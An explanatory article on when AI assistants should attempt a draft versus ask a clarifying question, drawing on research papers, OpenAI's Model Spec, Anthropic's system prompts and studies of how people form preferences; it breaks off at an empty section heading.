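# When an AI assistant should produce a draft instead of asking what the user wants

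## What is the choice between a draft and a question?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from text to produce text. People type requests to them in ordinary words and often leave out something that affects the result. The assistant can then use the ask-first strategy, which is to ask a clarifying question about what the user wants before attempting the task. Or it can use the draft-first strategy, which is to produce a draft, a concrete attempt at the work that the user may use, correct or reject. Librarians, designers and programmers faced the same choice with their clients long before language models existed.

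Suppose a user types "write a toast for my sister's wedding" and nothing else. An ask-first assistant might reply only: "What is your sister's name, and would you like the toast to be funny or solemn?" A draft-first assistant might reply with this:

> Good evening, everyone. I have known the bride longer than almost anybody here, and she has asked me to keep most of what I know to myself. My sister has never done anything by halves. When she was learning to bake, we ate bread for a month. When she loves people, she turns up early, stays late and does the washing-up. Today she is marrying a man who noticed all that and had the sense to hold on to her. Please raise your glasses to the two of them.

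Unlike the question, the toast gives the user something complete to read out at the wedding. But to write it, the assistant guessed that the tone should be light, that under a minute is long enough, and that the sister is marrying a man. It also made up the detail about the bread and left out the sister's name, which it didn't know. If some of this is wrong, the user says so and the assistant tries again. The correction and the new attempt together are called a repair.

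### Underspecified and ambiguous requests

A request is underspecified when it leaves open something that affects whether the result will suit the user. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes such requests as missing essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible." An ambiguous request is an underspecified request with a few distinct readings that each call for a different result. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query about senior employees, where seniority could mean age, rank or date of joining. The toast request is underspecified but not ambiguous in this sense, because the meaning of "wedding toast" is clear and the acceptable toasts don't fall into a few distinct groups.

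Researchers define these terms differently. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, separates ambiguity, where several readings are reasonable, from "missingness", where a key requirement is absent. *LHAW* (2026), which concerns long tasks, reserves "underspecification" for requests that nobody could complete without the missing information. The toast request would probably not count by that standard, since the assistant did write a toast. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language, and underspecification as dependent on both the request and its context. For example, an assistant that can read the wedding invitation in the user's email already has the sister's name, so the same seven-word request leaves less unspecified. The broad sense of "underspecified" is the useful one for the choice between drafting and asking,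 because the assistant has to decide what to do next regardless of why the information is missing.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how underspecified a problem is by k, the size of the smallest set of missing facts that would settle the answer whatever those facts turn out to be. If all you know about an animal is that it can swim, it might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three more facts (whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers) tell all four apart, and no two of them are enough, so k is 3. But if the animal is a shark, a first question about gills would identify it at once.

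The measure works only when a request has a single right answer, which a request for a toast does not. Dutta and colleagues give a definition that also covers requests with many good answers. They write A(q) for the set of valid solutions to a request q, and call the request ambiguous if A(q) has more than one member, which is a looser use of the word than the one above. Each user then has a preference set P, the minimal list of specifications that picks out the solution this user intends. When the possible solutions are endless, P contains only what the user cares about, and the assistant may settle everything else in any reasonable way. The size of a gap therefore depends on the user as well as on the wording of the request. For example, a user who cares only about the toast's tone and length has a P with two members, even if thousands of toasts would satisfy both.

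Leaving a requirement out of the instructions often does no harm. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three jobs (explaining code, advising on trips, describing products) and checked how often three models met each one when the instructions didn't mention it. In 41.1% of cases, the models met the requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact rates have probably changed, but the pattern makes sense because convention can settle only some of what the instructions leave out.

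Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of their requests. They collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers using a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They then selected conversations in which a researcher had reworded the request after receiving an answer, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked the right technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as its format or the criteria for a comparison. These categories are more useful than the 176 out of 203 figure, which doesn't estimate how often requests in general fall short, because the study covered only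 three researchers and only conversations in which they had reworded something.

### Three kinds of gap

What the assistant can do about a gap depends on what the user has in mind at the time. Three cases need separating.

The first is a fact the user knows, such as the sister's name. If asked, the user can give it in one word. The assistant won't guess it correctly, but can leave a blank in the draft or, as in the toast above, word the draft so that it doesn't need the fact.

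The user may also have already made a choice without mentioning it, such as deciding that the toast should be funny. Asking would reveal this as easily as it would reveal the name. An assistant that writes a draft instead has to guess, but its guess is far more likely to be right than a guess at a name, because there are few options and some are more common than others.

The third is a choice the user has not yet made. They may never have considered how much teasing their sister would put up with in front of her new in-laws. If the assistant asks, they can only say they aren't sure or make up an answer on the spot.

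*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) makes a similar distinction using terms from the economics of information. People can state a preference about a "search" feature of a product as soon as they are asked. They need to see examples first for an "experience" feature, and they need an explanation for a "credence" feature. For example, someone who has never given a toast might need to hear who normally thanks whom before having any view about it. The scheme does not distinguish the sister's name from a settled decision to be funny, because a question works equally well for both, but the difference between them starts to matter when the assistant drafts.

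Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person saw a question about each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions outright, and 44% of participants used all three responses. People went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of those where they asked for an explanation. However, any written preference counted, and we don't know whether people would have stood by what they wrote. The interface may also have encouraged people to ask for help by offering it at every step. Still, 28% of participants had called themselves very familiar with sweaters, and even they all asked for help with at least one feature.

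The same feature also fell into different classes for different people, with gender the only exception. So nobody can draw up one list, for everyone, of what to ask about and what to show. One sibling may already know whether they want something funny or solemn while another hasn't decided, even though both make the same request.

Tests of assistants can hide this. Dutta and colleagues use a user simulator, a program that plays the user, and give it all of P from the start. If the assistant asks about something in P, the simulator answers. If the assistant asks about anything else, the simulator replies, "Please proceed with your best judgment." The simulator can represent someone who knows what they want or someone who doesn't care, but not someone who cares and hasn't decided.

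### The two jobs of a draft

A draft may already be what the user needs. If the guesses in the toast happen to suit them, they can use it as written, with no further exchange.

The draft also prompts a reaction, which gives the assistant information about all three kinds of gap. The user reads "a man" and corrects a fact: the sister is marrying a woman. They ask for something more serious, which they had wanted all along. Then the joke about the bread makes them uneasy, and they realise that they don't want jokes at their sister's expense, a preference they couldn't have stated before reading it.

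*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models this process formally. In its example, a user wants a personal essay about a hard lesson and can say only that it should have "maybe a unique tone". When asked what type, the user has no answer. The user finds a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down revision too distant, and after several more turns arrives at a narrative that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained. The model represents the user's wishes as a tree that runs from vague to specific, and the user can state only the wishes they have already discovered. A reply uncovers a more specific wish if it asks about it directly or contains an example that satisfies it. Near misses also count towards uncovering a wish, because several of them together can reveal it.

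Some questions can also do this second job. In the model, "What tone?" fails where "personal, but composed?" could succeed, because the second question gives the user something to recognise. Kim and colleagues assume that the user's wish already exists in some latent form, but they acknowledge that real people may instead form their wishes from what the assistant shows them, which would give the assistant more influence over the outcome.

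Reference librarians already worked this way in the 1960s. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* draws on taped interviews with special librarians from that decade and describes four stages of a need: a vague dissatisfaction the person can't put into words, a rambling idea of it, a clear statement, and the question they bring to the desk, adjusted to what they think the library can supply. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned out to concern a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. The librarian had to work back from the adjusted question to the need. Sometimes the librarian paused to do a brief search and returned with "Is this what you mean?", offering the results as a small draft that nobody expected to be final. Librarians also sometimes asked why the person wanted the information, because people who couldn't define what they wanted could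 often explain what it was for. For the toast, the equivalent would be asking who will be in the room. Taylor's evidence is librarians' own accounts of their practice, and it doesn't include a count of how often either method worked.

### Replies between the extremes

A bare question and a silent draft are the two ends of a range. Four replies lie between them:

- A draft with stated assumptions is a full attempt accompanied by the guesses behind it, which the assistant says openly so that the user can correct them ("I've assumed a light tone and a male partner").
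- A draft followed by one question is a full attempt that ends by asking about a single gap, such as whether there is a family story to put in place of the bread.
- Several short variants are brief alternative attempts that differ in some important respect, for instance a funny opening and a solemn one.
- An outline is a plan of the work without the finished wording: a greeting, one childhood story, a line about the partner, the toast itself.

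These differ in how well they do the two jobs. An outline or three opening lines would give the user something to react to, but of the three, only a draft with stated assumptions would be ready to read out that same evening. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool, gives the user more to react to by turning qualities such as warmth or directness into controls, on the reasoning that a writer may recognise a wish they could not have named.

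The difference between a silent draft and one with stated assumptions is easy to overlook because the toast could be word for word the same. Wen and colleagues distinguish the two in their classification of how research agents handle an underspecified request. An agent may ask, state an assumption and proceed, or answer with no sign of having noticed that anything was missing. Stated assumptions show the user where to check; otherwise the user has to spot each guess unaided, and a guess that reads smoothly is easy to miss.

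### How training shapes the reply

Which of these replies a user gets depends partly on the instructions that the company behind the assistant has written, and partly on how developers trained the model. A new language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to turn one into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of requests with good replies. Next they collect preference data, which record which of two or more replies to the same request a person or another model preferred, and use them to train a reward model that assigns a reply a single score for quality. Finally, the language model generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually relate preferences to scores with the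 Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r(A) and r(B) are the replies' scores. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is one point higher.

Training pushes a model to raise a score called the reward signal, which need not come from a reward model. In mathematics, it can come from an automatic check of the answer, though no such check exists for a toast. It can also come from a user simulator. Kim and colleagues give a reply one point for every wish it helps the simulated user discover and subtract up to one point for excessive length. Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the recorded choices.

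Suppose a rater sees the question alone and the full toast side by side and has to pick one. As Lambert points out, the recorded preference means only that the chosen reply was better than the other one shown. Developers also normally collect a preference on only the last reply in a conversation, so the rater can't judge the toast that the assistant would have written after hearing the answers, or the repairs that the first toast would have needed.

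## What do AI companies tell their assistants to do?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish instructions on when their assistants should ask a clarifying question. Both companies generally prefer drafting first, but they differ over the exceptions. OpenAI would have the assistant ask in one case that closely resembles the wedding toast. The instructions are evidence of what the companies want, but the models may behave differently, and only experiments can show whether the advice is good.

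### OpenAI's default

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 has a section on what to do when the assistant isn't sure what the user wants. According to this section, the assistant rarely knows everything about the user's intent, so it has to balance the risk of acting on incomplete information against the drawbacks of asking for more.

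OpenAI wants the assistant to look for missing information itself first, by checking the context, searching files or browsing the web. It should ask the user only if it is still uncertain, and even then it can often state an assumption instead of asking a trivial question, which would waste the user's time and attention. Unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, or the task is too ambiguous or difficult with the information available, the assistant "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what further information would help. Where it can, it should ask and start preliminary work at the same time to avoid delay.

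So by default, the assistant should write a draft and either state its assumptions or hint at what is missing. OpenAI worries most about mistakes such as a wrong financial transaction or a text meant for a spouse that goes to an ex. The user can't undo those, but can ignore a badly written toast.

The section has the status of a "guideline", the weakest of the five levels of authority that OpenAI gives to instructions. A user can override a guideline without mentioning it if the context or their history makes their wishes clear. Someone who writes "interview me about this first" should get questions, and a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can tell the models never to ask any.

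### Four examples

OpenAI illustrates the section with sample requests and replies, labeling each reply as compliant or a violation. In one, a user wants help writing a Valentine's Day card to their husband. The compliant reply asks what the user has in mind, whether the card should be romantic, funny or a mix, and whether there are any memories or qualities to mention. It doesn't include a card. The violation is a card with a blank for the husband's name and some lines about love as a guiding light. OpenAI objects that a completely generic card "would not really advance the conversation."

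OpenAI says the assistant should guess and state its assumptions when a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The compliant reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and ends by inviting the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. Asking whether they meant New York or Minnesota is a violation. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that Rochester, New York, is larger and has better-known universities, so most people who ask will already have their answer, and anyone who meant Minnesota will notice the mistake in the first line.

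In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants". The assistant should ask whether they mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri Giants, who play baseball in Japan. If it remembers from earlier conversations that the user is a San Francisco fan, it should give that team's roster without asking. Giving the same roster without any such memory is a violation, which OpenAI annotates as "Guessing without any context". The example's heading also permits a comprehensive answer, though OpenAI doesn't show one. Such an answer would be long, because the two American teams alone have nearly eighty players.

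The remaining request comes from a developer, meaning someone who builds software on OpenAI's models. The developer asks the model to translate a short Python function into JavaScript and to output only valid JavaScript. The function reads a settings file, and JavaScript handles files differently in a web browser than in Node.js, which runs it outside the browser. The compliant reply assumes Node.js and says so in a comment at the top of the code, which the computer ignores. Asking about the environment is a violation, because a question isn't JavaScript and would break the developer's format instruction. OpenAI also notes that developers often feed the model's output straight into an application, so there may be nobody to answer.

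### Does one rule explain all four?

A wrong guess wastes little time in any of these cases, because the user can read and reject a bland card or the wrong roster in a few moments. An assistant that considered only this wasted time would always guess, so it can't explain why the cases are treated differently. The number of possible readings doesn't explain it either. "Rochester" and "the Giants" can each refer to several things, yet OpenAI wants a guess for one and a question for the other.

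One rule that fits is to attempt the task if a draft is likely enough to be useful, given how much trouble a question would cause in that setting. The card doesn't meet this test because the assistant lacks the memories that would make it worth sending, and the user is there to supply them. The Rochester answer will probably be right, but the Giants answer probably won't be until the assistant knows which team the user follows. Node.js is a good guess for the code because the function reads a file from disk, and asking a question could break the developer's program.

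But the rule fits partly because it is loose. OpenAI doesn't say how likely a meaning must be before the assistant should guess, so it is unclear whether two-thirds of people meaning the baseball team when they ask about the Giants would be enough. The Rochester and Giants examples also differ in more than the odds. The approved Rochester answer ends with an offer to correct the city, while the rejected Giants answer makes no such offer. The annotation suggests that OpenAI objects to the guess itself, but the examples don't show whether "Here is the San Francisco roster; tell me if you meant the football team" would be acceptable.

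OpenAI's preference for asking three questions over drafting the card is the verdict most open to challenge. Its reason considers only whether the user could use the draft, and ignores that a draft can also prompt a reaction. The line about the guiding light might remind someone that the card should mention the week it rained on their honeymoon. The rejected card is also a weak example of a draft, because it states no assumptions and doesn't invite corrections. A fairer comparison would set the questions against a short card with a definite tone, followed by a request for one shared memory. That reply would also follow OpenAI's own advice to ask and work at the same time. The example shows that three questions are better than a bad draft, but it doesn't show that they are better than a decent one.

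Judging by the card, OpenAI would probably have wanted the assistant to ask about the wedding toast too. The toast in the previous section is livelier than the rejected card, which was generic, but only because the assistant made up a month of home-made bread. The user would have to catch that invention before the speech.

Two further examples in the same section test the rule. In one, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should ask for the name of the medicine. OpenAI marks both guessing ibuprofen and flatly replying "I can't answer that" as violations. This case is easy because a guess is unlikely to be right and a mistake could hurt someone.

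In the other, a user asks which questions to put to their nurse before a procedure. Replying "You should ask her" is a violation, because nobody has told the assistant that the nurse is a woman. Asking about the nurse's gender would be silly, though, since the advice doesn't depend on it. The compliant reply repeats "your nurse", which avoids the problem in the same way as leaving the sister's name out of the toast. OpenAI's general advice about weighing a guess against a question doesn't mention that the assistant can sometimes avoid both.

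### How OpenAI's advice has changed

In its first Model Spec, published in May 2024, OpenAI told the model to ask rather than guess when a request was markedly unclear. The heading for this advice was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the list of defaults reproduced in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. By February 2025 the heading had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as Mowshowitz recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October 2025 version added "Consider uncertainty" to the start, which made asking the last of three instructions in the heading.

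OpenAI may want a smaller change in behaviour than the headings suggest. A request that was "markedly unclear" under the 2024 version would often be "too ambiguous" under the 2025 version, so the assistant could be expected to ask about the Giants under both. The versions differ most on requests that are only somewhat unclear, such as the one about Rochester. In 2024 OpenAI left the model to infer that it shouldn't ask about these, but in 2025 it told the model to guess and to say what it had guessed.

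OpenAI has revised its Model Spec at least twice since. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) announced principles for users under 18 in December 2025. The larger revision came on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and dropped most of its detailed rules about style.

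The new version seems to continue the old one on assumptions and questions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, summarises the new guidance on context as telling the model to disclose its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently, when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the two texts similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz reads the new one as telling the model to cover all the possible meanings of an ambiguous question, if possible, and to seek clarification as needed. For the Giants question, covering them all would mean giving the comprehensive answer that OpenAI had already permitted a year earlier.

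Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The changed bank details seem to be one of these. They are a common sign of fraud, the payment may be hard to recover, and checking takes the user a few seconds, so every consideration favours asking. The Valentine's card is more useful because the considerations conflict, even if OpenAI's verdict on it is doubtful.

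The most substantial addition concerns memory. An assistant that remembers the user has less to ask about, and in the Giants example, memory alone turned a violation into a compliant reply. The 2026 version limits how the model uses what it remembers. KIberblick reports that the model shouldn't use context just because it is available, and that it should keep what the user said apart from what it has inferred. It also shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Suppose the person who wants the toast asked last year for a solemn speech at a retirement party. That says little about the tone they want at a wedding, and if they now ask for something funny, that instruction overrides anything the model has inferred.

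A draft based on memory also makes silent guesses harder to spot, because a user who never mentioned a preference in this conversation has little reason to suspect that the assistant has applied one. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because this undermines the person's ability to choose for themselves. The passage is about more serious matters than toasts, but it also supports stating assumptions, which becomes more useful the more an assistant relies on what it remembers.

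### Anthropic's system prompts

Anthropic gives much of its advice on this point in system prompts, the text a company places before the user's first message in every conversation. It publishes the prompts it uses in the Claude apps. In those from 2025, Anthropic already told Claude to do its best with an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, it included a separate section on this, labelled "acting_vs_clarifying", which favoured making an attempt over interviewing the user first.

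Two months later, Anthropic had returned to a single sentence on the subject. *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of the company's page for that model's prompt, gives the text in English. According to the prompt, Claude doesn't always ask questions, but when it does, it avoids asking more than one per reply and "tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification."

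Anthropic may have shortened the text without changing its mind. Training also shapes this habit, and a company can cut an instruction once the model follows it unprompted. But the sentence leaves more to the model's judgement, because it includes no examples or list of exceptions. "Address" could mean writing a complete draft, giving a partial answer, or briefly saying what the reply depends on.

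Even read generously, Anthropic's instruction conflicts with OpenAI's verdict on the Valentine's card. The reply OpenAI approves asks three questions and doesn't attempt a card, which goes against both parts of the instruction. Under Anthropic's instruction, Claude should write some sort of card and then ask for one thing, perhaps a memory of the husband. The two companies would agree about Rochester. On the Giants, Claude would presumably say something about the most likely team, or about several teams, before asking which one the user meant.

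Anthropic forbids one kind of guess outright. When a request involves content directed at a minor, Claude must not add unstated assumptions that make the request seem safer than it was as written, such as reading amorous language as platonic. Most guesses about a user's wishes are charitable, which normally makes a draft useful, but here a charitable guess could lead Claude to help with something harmful.

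Under the prompt, Claude should also check whether a file the user mentions is actually there, because people sometimes forget to upload it. OpenAI similarly advises searching the available context before asking the user. If the file is missing, even an assistant that prefers to draft first has to ask for it, because it has nothing to draft from.

Anthropic's constitution, a broader document about the values and character the company wants Claude to have, is more balanced than the prompts. It says Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and should ask for clarification when the ambiguity is genuine. The constitution and the prompts are compatible if "genuine" excludes most everyday vagueness, such as a request for a toast that doesn't mention its length. They conflict when a request has two equally likely readings, because the constitution then favours asking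 and the prompts still call for an attempt first.

### Microsoft's advice to designers

Microsoft's guidance for people who design AI products sounds closer to asking first. It recommends that a system find out which of several possible things the user wants before doing any of them. For example, if someone tells their phone to call Alex and has two contacts with that name, the phone should show both and wait for the user to choose.

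The disagreement with OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller than it looks, because a phone call is an action, while a toast is only text that the user can discard before anyone else hears it. A call to the wrong Alex can't be undone. An assistant can also disambiguate by showing options instead of asking a question. Software that completes a sentence as the user types can show three or four endings and let the user pick one. An assistant could likewise draft several short versions of the toast and let the user choose.

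Microsoft's advice also suits ambiguous requests better than other underspecified ones. If a request could refer to either of two people called Alex, the assistant can list both and the user can pick one. But it can't list every possible Valentine's card, and if the user chose between "romantic" and "funny", the assistant still wouldn't know about the honeymoon.

### Users who would rather be interviewed

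Some users objected to the instruction for Opus 4.7 because they prefer the assistant to interview them before it starts. They have a good case when the task is large and they have already made many of the decisions. Answering four questions about a long report is quicker than reading the report, working out which guesses were wrong and explaining each one. An interview can also bring up things the user would have forgotten to mention.

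Anthropic's limit of one question per reply could make things worse for these users. In the animal puzzle that Huang and colleagues use, three missing facts were needed to settle every case. Under the limit, a request like that could take three exchanges, and the user would have an attempt to read in each, whereas asking all three questions in one message would take a single exchange. The limit protects people from long lists of questions, but it also stops Claude from giving a short questionnaire to someone who would be happy to fill it in.

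The companies would probably reply that a user who wants questions first can override the default with a one-sentence request. OpenAI acknowledges that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts" and ranks this one among the easiest to override. Anthropic lets people save preferences that apply across their conversations, and has Claude point out such settings to anyone who might benefit from them. The companies could add that someone who gets an unwanted draft can skip it and answer the question beneath it, while someone who wanted a draft and got questions still has nothing to use.

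That reply works well for the people who complained, who know what they want and how to ask for it, but less well for beginners. Someone who has never given a wedding toast may not know that the assistant could interview them first, or that this would help, and so won't ask for it. Complaints from experienced users don't show how many such people there are, and neither OpenAI's section nor Anthropic's sentence includes figures on how many users would prefer to be asked.

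## Can people say what they want before they see an attempt?

Asking a clarifying question helps little when the user hasn't decided on the answer. The case for drafting first therefore rests partly on the psychological claim that people form many of their preferences while choosing. Most of the evidence comes from gambling, shopping and flat-hunting, so it applies to writing a toast only by analogy.

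### Preferences formed on the spot

Slovic argues in a 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, that people facing an important, complex or unfamiliar choice form their preferences when asked for them, rather than consulting a complete ranking of their options as economists traditionally assumed. They use shortcuts, such as comparing the options on whichever feature seems most important. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) reach a similar conclusion about shoppers in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*. Because shoppers can process only so much information, they construct their preferences in ways that depend on the task.

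If people consult a ranking, two equivalent ways of asking should produce the same order. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1973) tested this at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Participants saw pairs of bets played with 25-cent chips. In a typical pair, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets win nine chips on average. Participants first chose one bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

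They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. According to Slovic, people choosing between bets look mainly at the chance of winning, whereas people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so that amount strongly influences the price they set.

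Indifference between two bets with the same average value doesn't seem to explain the reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel used pairs with unequal averages and larger payoffs, and still found many reversals. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding and designed their experiments around thirteen possible objections, but they found reversals too.

Reversals also occur outside gambling. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

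Asking a question and showing a draft may also elicit different preferences. Someone asked whether a toast should be funny or solemn might think about what a good sibling ought to want and say solemn, then prefer the funny version when they see both. Preference reversals don't show which response to trust. But the user will eventually read a toast aloud, so their reaction to a draft is closer to the real decision than their choice of adjective.

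### Preferences that people have but don't state

The opposing view is that people usually know what they want and just haven't typed it. This is true of the sister's name, and often of a budget or a deadline. Other cases are harder to judge. In the logs Wen and colleagues studied, researchers usually added missing information to their requests, but they did so after seeing an answer, so they may have known the information all along or worked it out from the answer.

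The best evidence for stable preferences in Slovic's review comes from experimental markets. Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) finally got rid of preference reversals by having people trade repeatedly, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have had stable preferences and learned to report them accurately, or the market may have taught them to be consistent even if they had no preference at the start. Practice and feedback matter in both cases, and most people get little of either with wedding toasts.

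An experimenter could test whether people already have preferences or construct them by showing two groups different first examples. The groups should end up wanting much the same thing if their preferences already existed, but different things if they constructed them. The second possibility is one reason to worry about anchoring. Asking the same person in two ways, as in the casino experiment, tests the same idea without examples.

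Both views can be right about different parts of one request. Someone may be quite sure that they don't want to embarrass their sister, but have no opinion on the joke about the bread until they read it. The value is stable, but they have to work out what it implies for this joke.

The distinction also affects how much responsibility falls on whoever provides the example. Slovic cites the philosopher MacLean on doctors who share decisions with their patients. If patients form their preferences while the doctor explains the options, the doctor helps construct them, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. An assistant that writes a toast for someone with no settled views is in a similar position, though the stakes are much lower.

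### Reacting to an example

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest products and other items, have worked on this problem since the 1990s. In example critiquing, the program shows a person an item and the person says what they would change, for example "like this, but cheaper". *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) illustrates the method with a student looking for somewhere to live.

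The student says only that the rent should be low. She would also like an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, but hasn't said so. The program shows her the cheapest option, a furnished room for 400 Swiss francs, and she realises she doesn't want the furniture. It then shows an unfurnished apartment for 600 francs, 14 minutes away, and she asks for something closer. A program that keeps track of all her wishes now finds an unfurnished studio for 600 francs, five minutes away, which is the best choice for her.

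A program that responds only to her latest complaint never finds a suitable apartment. It offers one seven minutes away for 800 francs. When she objects to the price, it goes back to the one that was too far away, and the cycle repeats. A writing assistant can fail in the same way if, while shortening the toast, it brings back a joke the user had already rejected.

Viappiani and colleagues use the same student to show how a question can go wrong. If the program had first asked whether she wanted a room, a studio or an apartment, she would have said "apartment". She doesn't mind which she gets, but she knows that apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. Her answer would steer the program away from the studio that would suit her best. They call her stated preference for an apartment a means objective, a stand-in for what she actually wants. Similarly, a person who is asked how long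 the toast should be might say "one minute" for fear of boring the guests, when a funny three-minute toast would have been fine. Such an answer is worse than "I don't know" because the assistant will act on it.

To test the method, Viappiani and colleagues had 40 students search real housing listings with two versions of a program. One version showed the six places that best matched the preferences the student had stated. The other showed the three best matches and three suggestions, which were places likely to become the best choice if the student had a preference they hadn't mentioned. Afterwards, each student looked through all 100 listings to find the one they liked best. The search counted as a success if the student had already picked that listing while using the program.

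Among the students who started without suggestions, 45% had found their best option before they used the version with suggestions, and 80% had found it afterward. The other group started with suggestions and reached 72%, then fell to 67% without them, so practice alone doesn't explain the first group's improvement. Students also stated more preferences with suggestions (5.8 on average) than without them (4.8). Each group had only 20 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

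Both versions used examples, so the study mainly shows that the choice of examples matters. An example close to what someone has already said gives them little reason to mention anything new. For the toast, three light-hearted variants would probably reveal less about what the user wants than one light-hearted toast and one that mentions a grandparent who has died.

*Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani et al.) comes closer to comparing examples with questions. Some people filled in a form about their preferences and received a list of the closest matches, while others critiqued examples. Critiquing led to almost three times the decision accuracy for only slightly more effort. But a form is a crude way to ask, because it puts the same questions to everyone, whereas a good interviewer would adapt each question to the last answer.

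Letting people critique in their own terms also seems to help. Chen and Pu's *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents* compared a program that let users make their own critiques with one that proposed critiques to choose from. Users who made their own critiques decided more accurately and with less mental effort. So an assistant that ends a draft with "Shorter, funnier or more formal?" may learn less than one that lets the user say what is wrong with the draft.

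Questions and examples can also work together. Viappiani and colleagues describe ExpertClerk, a program by Shimazu that imitates a shop assistant. It asks questions to narrow the range, then proposes three contrasting items. Shimazu found that using both was more efficient than using either alone. A shop assistant can show three items with almost no effort because the goods already exist, while a writing assistant has to produce each draft and the user has to read it.

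### What people don't foresee about a language model

Even someone with clear preferences may not realise which of them to tell the assistant. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam et al., 2023) uses the term "gulf of envisioning" for the difficulty of forming an intention and wording it to get the desired response from a language model. The name builds on Norman's (1988) gulf of execution, which is the difficulty of working out how to make a device do what you want, and his gulf of evaluation, which is the difficulty of understanding what it did.

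Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf of envisioning into three gaps:

- The capability gap is not knowing what the model can do. Someone may not ask for a toast in the style of their late father's speeches because it doesn't occur to them that the assistant could write one from a few old recordings.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to say what is needed. "Make it warm" could describe almost any wedding toast.
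- The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the model or how to judge the result. A person who has heard only two toasts in their life may not be able to tell whether this one is any good.

A clarifying question helps most with the instruction gap, because the user learns from it what information the assistant could use. It helps less with the intentionality gap, since someone who has answered "warm" still can't picture the toast they will get. A draft lets them see it, but if they can't judge toasts, they may accept a mediocre one. They might also need an explanation, as Saracay and colleagues found for some features of a sweater.

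The gulf of envisioning is a framework for thinking about the problem, not a measure of how common it is. The logs collected by Wen and colleagues are better evidence of that, though they cover only three researchers using one kind of tool. Better models haven't made the idea obsolete. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge, and calls for interfaces that make models easier to guide and for models that understand their users better. But a better understanding of users can help only so much when they haven't said what they want or don't know yet.

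### An experiment that favoured questions

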